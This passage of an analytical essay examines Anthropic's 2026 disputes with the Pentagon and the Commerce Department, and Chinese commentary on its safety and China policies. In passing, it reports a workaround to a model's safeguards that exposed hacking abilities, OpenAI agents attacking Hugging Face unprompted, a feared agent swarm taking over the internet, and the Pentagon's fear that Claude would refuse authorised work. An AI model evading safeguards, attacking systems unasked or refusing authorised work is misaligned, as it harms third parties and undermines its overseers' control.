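Anthropic was already a willing military supplier. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

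Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude, so it might never have found out if officers had broken the terms. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

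Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he considered today's AI too unreliable to run them. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

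### The ultimatum and the ban

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems through suppliers. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that the first threat treated his company as a danger and the second its product as essential.

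That afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that reached the company on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) stressed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to work done directly for the department.

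The two sides kept negotiating. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here". Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the military switched to other models.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. Fudan University notes that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks for lawful operations. Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon could buy from companies that did not insist on them.

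### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had not given it a chance to respond first. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

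The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, refused in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supply during a conflict. The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

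Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but the California ruling blocks the wider ban.

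### The June directive

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever they lived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

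The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that let it identify software vulnerabilities. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that gave users the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws. It also objected to the procedure. Earlier that week Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail.

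In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. According to DW, it also agreed to look for security risks proactively. Thomas and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in his letter, reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove suggests that Anthropic also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because open hostility with the administration could have obstructed its stock market listing.

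The June episode shows that a company's ability to resist the state depends heavily on which power the state uses. In February the Pentagon needed Anthropic's signature on a contract, which the company could withhold. In June the government used its authority over exports, and Anthropic complied the same day. However, June is not a clear example of ethical limits giving way, because the government was demanding more caution than Anthropic thought necessary.

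### What Chinese commentators concluded

TMTPost made the state-power argument most dramatically. In ChinaTalk's translation, it wrote that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics are destined to end up "under the wheels of power", and that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence has never had a neutral zone. This prediction was too pessimistic about Anthropic. The company lost its Pentagon business, but it kept both limits, and in May investors still valued it at close to $1 trillion.

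The prediction may be more accurate for companies that watched the dispute. Weijin Research called the dispute a warning for entrepreneurs and skilled workers, and asked whether any technology company was safe in such a political climate. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies made a similar argument to the court, saying that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers.

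Gao Lingyun argued that "national security" had become a political tool, and Judge Lin supported that argument by writing that the "empty invocation" of national security did not entitle the government to punish critics. Gao also told Chinese media, in remarks quoted by the Atlantic Council, that arbitrary definitions of national security lose their moral authority. Gao thought the government used the term to make companies serve its interests, but Anthropic still refused. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have compelled Anthropic to comply, but he did not use it.

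Several commentators in the Atlantic Council's survey blamed the labs themselves. American companies call AI vital to national security to win contracts and favourable rules, which strengthens the state's claim to control it. Amodei, for example, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If the comparison is right, it is hard to see why any government would let a private company decide how to use the technology.

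This does not explain the February demand well, since Hegseth wanted the same clause from every AI supplier, whatever it had said about China. It fits June better, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview over its hacking ability and the government then treated the next models as dangerous exports. Three days after the directive, Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University published a similar argument that Anthropic had aligned itself with US national strategy partly to repair relations with the administration, and that a company which relies too much on state power may have that power used against it.

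According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers thought China had settled the matter years ago by never pretending that commercial AI companies could set their own limits on military use. A user of the Taiwanese forum PTT made a similar point less admiringly, asking whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare tell the Chinese army how it could use his model.

China has settled who decides, but not necessarily what the military should be allowed to do. In his People's Daily article, Zhu Qichao described how soldiers are changing from operators inside a weapons system to supervisors outside it. He considered making such weapons follow human ethics when they act alone to be one of the field's greatest challenges, a worry close to Anthropic's. If the Chinese state sets the wrong limits, a company is unlikely to object in public, and it is hard to imagine a court siding with one that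 did. The American dispute was messy, but foreigners learned from it which restrictions the US military was unwilling to accept.

### Whether the limits protect only Americans

Yao Xu and Guo Borui also questioned whom Anthropic's limits protect. In his June policy essay, Amodei proposed to "ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons". They replied that the danger from such weapons crosses national borders, so a policy meant to protect humanity would apply everywhere. They thought limiting the ban to domestic use turned AI safety into a matter of American security and brought Anthropic closer to Trump's "America First" agenda.

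Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon support this argument on surveillance. The limit covers Americans, so it doesn't protect a person in Shanghai, and Amodei's February statement explicitly supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. Yao and Li had already pointed to a Wall Street Journal report, published after the US raid targeting Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on how deeply Palantir's systems had integrated Claude into military intelligence work.

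The argument is wrong about the limit on weapons. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare anywhere, including the Taiwan Strait. The phrase that Yao Xu and Guo Borui quote comes from a legislative proposal in a part of Amodei's essay about civil liberties and state power. A ban on domestic use makes sense there as protection against a government that turns such weapons on its own people. Two days later, Fudan University's second essay described the contractual limit correctly, without the word "domestic".

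The weapons limit has a different weakness. It may not last, because it is based on AI being unreliable today, and Amodei has left open the possibility of lifting it once the technology improves. Until then it has some value to China, because an autonomous weapon that mistook a patrol boat for an attacker could start a conflict neither side wanted.

Amodei could reasonably answer that a government's surveillance of its own citizens threatens democracy in a way that spying on foreigners does not, and that China spies abroad too. This is a coherent principle about liberty that someone could sincerely hold, but it is not a universal safety principle, and it does not apply equally to friends and rivals.

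### The refusal as a costly signal

The dispute also supports the opposite inference, that Anthropic meant what it said, because Amodei refused knowing what Hegseth had threatened. Anthropic later told the California court that the full measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". More than 100 corporate customers told the company they were worried about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

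Anthropic's refusal is more informative about its motives because the limits were weak in practice. Anthropic could neither enforce them nor see whether the Pentagon obeyed them, so accepting the new clause would have changed little that it could observe. A company that cared only about money would have had a strong reason to sign.

The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little harm, since it still had federal contracts and its valuation had risen. Judge Lin attributed the limited harm to her order suspending the measures. A refusal's value as a signal depends on the losses a company expects when it refuses, and in February Anthropic could not have counted on a judge to prevent them. A better objection is that refusing was good for the brand. The earlier illustrative calculation, in which a sacrifice raised the chance that a lab was sincere from 30% to 68%, assumed that only 10%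 of strategic labs would make one. If the value of the brand led 25% of them to refuse, the chance of sincerity would rise only to about 46%.

The refusal is also evidence only about Anthropic's promises to limit how customers use Claude. Anthropic defied its government over one customer's use, but in the same week it withdrew its commitment to pause training rather than risk falling behind its competitors. The two limits are not equally good evidence of sincerity. Any manufacturer might refuse to sell a product for a task at which it could fail and kill people, so the weapons limit is partly ordinary prudence. The surveillance limit is better evidence because it depends more on conviction, but it matters less to China because it protects only Americans.

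Few Chinese commentators seem to have treated what Anthropic stood to lose as evidence of its sincerity. Xinzhi Observatory came closest when it argued that Anthropic drew red lines for both Washington and Chinese companies, but it based this on the consistency of Amodei's ideas, not on what he stood to lose. TMTPost assumed that Anthropic's people were sincere when it called them idealists, but it focused on their defeat. Fudan University noted that Anthropic said it could lose billions, but still treated the dispute as part of the company's brand.

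In Taiwan, Hsieh Pei-shiue of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research regarded Anthropic's refusal as a real constraint, but thought it might leave the world less safe. ChinaTalk quotes his warning that if other American companies followed Anthropic, the US military could fall behind while China developed autonomous weapons without restraint. He compared this to the treaty that kept the United States from building intermediate-range missiles while China, which had not joined, built its own.

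Resentment probably explains part of the silence on the mainland. Anthropic had cut off Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 and accused three Chinese labs of distillation in the same week as the Pentagon dispute, so Chinese readers had little reason to look for a favourable interpretation. Most of the translated commentary also dates from February and March, before either court had given a final ruling. Praise would have been politically awkward too, because it invites the question of whether a Chinese company could refuse its own military. These explanations are tentative because English-language newsletters and think tanks translated only some of what people wrote.

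Anyone who accepts lost revenue as evidence that Anthropic sincerely opposes mass surveillance should also accept it as evidence that the company sincerely wants to keep its technology from China, a conclusion Chinese readers would not welcome. Amodei says Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the Pentagon agreement was worth.

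### Beijing's interest in American disorder

The Atlantic Council cautions that Beijing benefits from presenting American AI governance as chaotic and making the US military's use of AI seem more dangerous. That is a good reason to check Chinese commentary for omissions. Chinese writers have applied a familiar American criticism of China to the US, asking how anyone can trust an AI system when the government can compel access to it. But the US government only threatened to compel access, and Anthropic could take it to court. ChinaTalk notes that China requires all companies to hand over user data on request.

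However, the claim of American disorder can be supported without Chinese sources. Judge Lin criticized the government's reasoning more harshly than most of the translated commentary did. Weijin Research drew on Dean Ball, an American policy writer who joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, when it asked whether any company was safe. ChinaTalk, the main English source for these Chinese reactions, signed the same brief. Its sympathies may have influenced which comments it translated, though it included plenty of mockery of Anthropic.

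The Atlantic Council also concedes that the commentary identifies a real contradiction. American labs promote their independence and trustworthiness as advantages over competitors, but it is unclear how long those claims can remain credible when national security authorities intervene. The US government had spent years warning that China would use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, then punished an American company for refusing to allow those uses.

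For customers abroad, the June directive is more worrying than the February dispute. The February dispute was about what the US military could do with Claude, and Anthropic kept its terms. In June, users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 within hours because of a problem the government had not explained to them or, in any detail, to Anthropic. Anthropic's own safety rules could not have prevented this, and under Lutnick's letter the government remains free to do it again.

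## Safety as a way to contain China

Chinese companies lost little when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, because Anthropic had already cut them off. Many Chinese commentators take that earlier ban, and what Anthropic wrote over the following year, as evidence that Western labs talk about safety to hold back Chinese AI. Claiming that China is the target goes further than complaining that Anthropic's limits protect only Americans.

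The suspicion predates the ban. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made American chip export controls more important. Geopolitechs translated a reply by a Chinese AI engineer, who thought the real issue was technological sovereignty and economic power. The engineer predicted that export controls might change the pace of competition but would not stop the spread of advanced AI. The dispute was then about a government policy that Amodei supported, but by the end of the year it was also about Anthropic's own rules.

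### The regional ban and the distillation accusations

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by firms from China or another country where it does not offer Claude, wherever the company operated. It said that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude for military work or to train competing models.

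Anthropic's ban depends on who owns a company. It excludes a Chinese-owned company in Singapore even if that company is more careful than an American one that can use Claude. Anthropic could answer that no safeguard protects a company from its own government. Chinese commentators later made much the same argument about Anthropic and the Pentagon.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It presented this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, arguing that a copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards.

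Commentators often replied with 贼喊捉贼, "the thief crying thief", meaning that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data it had scraped without permission. They had a point, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. Hypocrisy may make Anthropic's complaint unfair, but the company could still be right that copying models spreads dangerous abilities.

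According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese technology site 36Kr called Anthropic's accusation a lobbying document, timed to invoke the Chinese threat while the company was negotiating with the Pentagon. Anthropic did publish it on the day Hegseth summoned Amodei. But if the aim was to soften the Pentagon's position, it failed, because Hegseth issued his ultimatum the next day.

When Anthropic described how it had caught the labs, it said it could trace accounts to individual researchers from data about their queries. The Guancha columnist Guanxin called this the best possible advertisement for open-source AI, because it showed how closely the provider of a closed model can watch its users. ChinaTalk thought this a little presumptuous, since companies that sell access to open models can watch their customers too. Users can avoid this monitoring only by running a model on their own machines.

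Chinese officials raised a similar objection that summer. The industry ministry called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a serious security risk because it could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. A company that bans users by country has to find out where they are, so some of the data collection the ministry objected to may have been part of how Anthropic enforced its ban. In late August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cited the warning in a commentary that Sinocism published in translation. The account asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had come to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

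### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's policy paper of 14 May 2026, *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, was about China's whole AI industry. Liang and Hu summarise its two scenarios. In the one Anthropic preferred, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and largely sets the rules for AI. In the other, the two countries are roughly level, and China's strength in applying AI shifts the balance of power towards Beijing. To reach the first, Anthropic wanted Washington to tighten chip controls, restrict Chinese labs' access to American models, punish distillation, and promote American AI abroad.

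Science and Technology Daily published two replies. The first, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), is three sentences long and says that true high-tech enterprises despise the suppression of foreign competitors.

In their longer article, Liang and Hu say Anthropic has three aims: to make itself look superior by portraying Chinese labs as dependent on American chips and models, to turn political power against its rivals, and to win sales abroad. They think advising Washington on China is outside a technology company's role, and point to job advertisements for geopolitical analysts with salaries of up to $295,000.

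Liang and Hu cite Anthropic's high prices as evidence of anxiety and suggest that the company lower them. By one American firm's analysis, its models cost two to three times as much as comparable OpenAI models and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. Anthropic still finds buyers at these prices, so it is not obviously in trouble, although it would suffer more than a cheaper competitor if customers decided that Chinese models were good enough.

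Neither article mentions safety. In May and June, Global Times accused Anthropic of using the US government against competitors, a familiar complaint in any industry. In September, after Amodei published an essay covering both a slowdown and a set of restrictions on China, the paper added the charge that safety was a cover.

### What Amodei proposed in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of machines. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, while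 training continued.

Amodei set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a resident team from an outside body such as METR almost the same access as employees, so that the team can check the lab's promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever other labs did.
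- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Phoenix (凤凰网) described the options for global coordination in more detail. They ranged from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a worldwide cap on recursive self-improvement. Amodei had little hope for the most ambitious option, in which every frontier lab would slow sharply or pause for a time.

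"Global pacing will require cooperation with China," Anthropic's CEO wrote, as quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. But he also agreed with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) explains how the two ideas fit together. Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects would overtake them. He expected such projects to run risks that American companies were carefully preventing. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he thought they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

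Amodei therefore asked Washington to protect America's lead. He wanted it to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted action against distillation and the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He believed that if governments and companies did this well, it would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In the same essay, he promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead or companies' commercial advantage.

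Phoenix misread the figure and reported that Amodei wanted to keep a three-to-five-year technological lead over China. He was referring to the period in which he hoped to widen the lead, when he expected AI to matter most geopolitically. The lead Anthropic had called for in May was only one to two years.

### Which ministry said what

Asked about the essay on Monday 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance and served nobody's interest. He also called for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Those words match an initiative on open-source and inclusive AI that Xi Jinping had proposed at the BRICS summit over the weekend and that Guo described at the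 start of the same briefing, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026).

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) cites a Global Times article for its report that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But that article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), dates the ministry's statement to several days before the essay. The ministry was responding to the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, which had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract American models' abilities through distillation. The Associated Press also reports the statement as a response to those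 accusations.

Stan therefore seems to have linked a statement about the US government to a company chief executive's essay. The article's subheading mocks the commerce ministry for treating a personal blog post as White House policy, but the ministry does not appear to have done so.

The "Cold War script" in Stan's headline came from Global Times, not from any ministry. In the quoted remarks, Guo does not name Amodei or Anthropic, or mention containment. The foreign ministry had reason to be vague because Trump and Xi were due to meet in ten days, while a party newspaper could speak freely about a private American citizen. The containment reading is the position of an influential party-owned outlet. Officials have not contradicted it, but their own public reply was milder.

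### The case in Global Times

Global Times published its commentary on Sunday 13 September, and Beijing Daily reposted it the same day under a headline about America's "tech right" serving up a Cold War script. The commentary says the proposal looks at first like a call against *neijuan* (内卷), the Chinese term for exhausting and pointless competition. It accepts that AI has brought real dangers that all countries share, including loss of control. But it accuses Amodei of planning to strangle China's supply of technology first, open up a gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown.

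That summary is reasonable apart from the accusation of bad faith. The commentary then goes too far in claiming that the real purpose is to exclude China from global AI governance, along the lines of Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on technology supply chains. Amodei wanted China in the agreement, though on worse terms. Global Times itself reported five days later that he hoped to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development.

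The most practical argument in the commentary is that China is too large and too open a supplier of AI to leave out. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the Global Times as warning that leaving China out would increase the "risks of loss of control". Amodei would agree that a slowdown without China cannot last, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused. He and the Global Times differ over the terms on which China would join.

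The next day's article counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and interviewed three specialists. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, found it contradictory to ask China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. In principle a country can do both, as Washington and Moscow did when they negotiated arms limits during the Cold War while each tried to stay ahead. But when one side is trying to stay ahead, the other has less reason to believe that an agreement is meant to protect it.

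The other two emphasised money, so their comments support the commercial reading as much as the containment one. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which raises its valuation.

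On 16 September the paper turned to Americans who opposed any slowdown, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who thought both camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies were nervous about how quickly Chinese models were improving: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

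Qi's article is right that both camps treat an American lead as essential. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, the containment reading is as untestable as a commercial reading that treats every sacrifice as marketing. The camps also had a real disagreement, since Johnson thought that slowing American labs would help China, which would make Amodei's plan a poor way to contain it.

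Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published on 18 September, compared US AI companies' statements about slowing down with their conduct. Anthropic had agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders were turning a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else.

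The comparison is fair, but contracts for computing power are ambiguous evidence. Anthropic needs computing power to serve customers and study its models as well as to train new ones, and an outsider cannot tell from a contract how much will go to each. Amodei had also said that training would continue.

### Why a shared slowdown favours the leader

The Global Times articles imply a better argument than the charge of hypocrisy. If both countries slow down equally, the leading country keeps its lead, and if the other country also lacks the best chips, it falls further behind. A slowdown combined with chip controls therefore favors the leading country, even if everyone who proposes it is sincere.

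The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. One unit is the progress either country would make in a month at full speed.

| Over the next two years | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Only American labs slow, to half speed | 12 | 24 | 0 |
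| Both slow to half speed by agreement | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| American labs slow to half speed and chip controls do the same to China | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Both agree to half speed, but chip controls hold China to a third | 12 | 8 | 16 |

Even the equal agreement in the third row helps the leader more than it appears to. The lead is still 12 units, but at half speed China would need 24 months instead of 12 to cover it. Chinese critics fear the arrangement in the last row, because China accepts a limit and still loses ground.

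The first row may be the least realistic. If AI is speeding up AI research, the country with the best models will probably accelerate first, and its lead will grow if nobody slows down. A limit on recursive self-improvement would then hold back American labs more than Chinese ones, and China could gain from an agreement that formally kept it in second place. Neither the commentary nor the Global Times articles discuss this possibility. The argument depends on how much of the acceleration stays inside the leading labs, since Chinese labs that can copy or distil American advances would share in it.

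The unfairness of an equal slowdown also depends on the size of the American lead. Qi cites the Stanford AI Index's figure of a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models. If that figure measures the lead well, the slowdown would preserve very little advantage, and most of the unfairness would come from the chip controls. Bauschard doubts that any single figure can measure the lead, because a country can be ahead in frontier models and behind in robots, factories or electricity.

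### What the lead is for

Amodei can defend his plan with the same table. In the second row, American labs slow down alone and lose their whole lead in two years. If they won't accept that, they will slow down only when something slows China too, and chip controls can slow China without Beijing's consent. Their lead would then give them time for safety work. Someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe, and had little hope of an early agreement with China, could propose the same plan.

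A lab that sincerely wants a lead to make time for safety should use some of it to slow down, and this can be checked. Ma's prediction that no company would do so was too categorical. OpenAI has since cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But six weeks is a small part of a 12-month lead. If the lead grows over the next few years while American labs continue at full speed, the view that safety is a way to contain China will be much harder to dispute.

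The defence does not cover everything Amodei wrote. He said he feared Chinese military power even if Chinese labs avoided the technical risks, so he would want the United States to stay ahead of even perfectly safe Chinese AI, which is containment in the ordinary sense. He also told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei openly stated the restrictions that Global Times described as hidden in the essay. His openness about the rivalry does not make the safety argument a pretext, because a person can fear both advanced AI and the Chinese government.

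Amodei's weakest claim is that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. One of his two reasons for slowing down was an attack by an American company's agents, and he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. An American lead does not make AI safer if American labs have the same problem. Bauschard adds that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that it will obey whichever state owns it.

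### An unequal agreement can still reduce danger

A Chinese official could accept that the plan favours the United States and still think it makes China safer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members. China long condemned it as discriminatory, then joined in 1992 as one of the five. A swarm of agents that took over the internet would harm people in both China and the United States, so a slowdown that prevented this would benefit people in both countries, whichever country was ahead.

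However, the treaty promised the other states help with civilian nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. The controls Amodei asked for offer China nothing comparable. Speaking to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

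One answer is to make the restrictions part of the bargain. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. Restrictions that end when China accepts limits on its labs would help reach such a deal, while restrictions that stay in place whatever China does are containment. Amodei's aim of widening the lead for three to five years fits containment better, since a government seeking an early agreement would want to be able to lift the restrictions sooner.

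An unequal plan could also create new dangers. A larger American lead would give safety researchers more time, but it might make Chinese leaders feel that they had to act quickly. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

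Amodei's language may also make an agreement harder. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". The adviser also worried about Western voters, citing a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat. The adviser conceded that the study was about the public, not the leaders who would make the decision.

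### Fear of capability or fear of China

The main Chinese alternative to the containment reading comes from Xinzhi Observatory, a Guancha column. In February it traced Anthropic's quarrels with both China and the Pentagon to a belief that "highly capable AI is inherently dangerous". It said that by invoking national security against Chinese companies, Anthropic had in practice joined in the American story of technological competition with China. But it took the company's motive to be worry about "capability proliferation", not hostility to any nation. Much of the commentary in Global Times instead infers the company's motive from the effect of its actions.

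Xinzhi's account explains the Pentagon dispute better than the containment reading does, because a company whose main aim was to keep China behind would have had little reason to withhold anything from the US military. Xinzhi's account also explains Amodei's concern about stolen weights, which could end up with anyone.

The column's view fits some of Anthropic's other positions less well. The regional ban excludes customers based on who owns them. In a May paper, Anthropic asked Washington to promote American AI around the world. That would spread powerful AI further, although an American company that runs its models on its own servers can still cut off a foreign customer. In a September essay, Amodei warned specifically about a Chinese lead. The column appeared months before both, so its author may have changed their view since. Together, Anthropic's statements suggest that it fears powerful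 AI in general and thinks the Chinese government would be an especially dangerous owner of it.

### Distrust among engineers

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a long post on his WeChat blog the day after Amodei's essay appeared. His attack on Anthropic in the post became famous that month. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI models run efficiently on chips. He expected AI to match or surpass him at this work within six months to a year, and much of the post is about losing a craft he loves.

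In Zhang's translation, Liu foresaw either communism, in which AI makes everyone better off, or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He asked readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He compared that prospect, with what he admitted was some exaggeration, to "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because it publishes powerful models that anyone can use.

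The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to the Korean news site inews24. Zhang found sympathetic coverage in Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai, and overwhelming support in the comments on the blog, Zhihu and Xiaohongshu. Some commenters praised DeepSeek for its inclusive vision, and others dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism.

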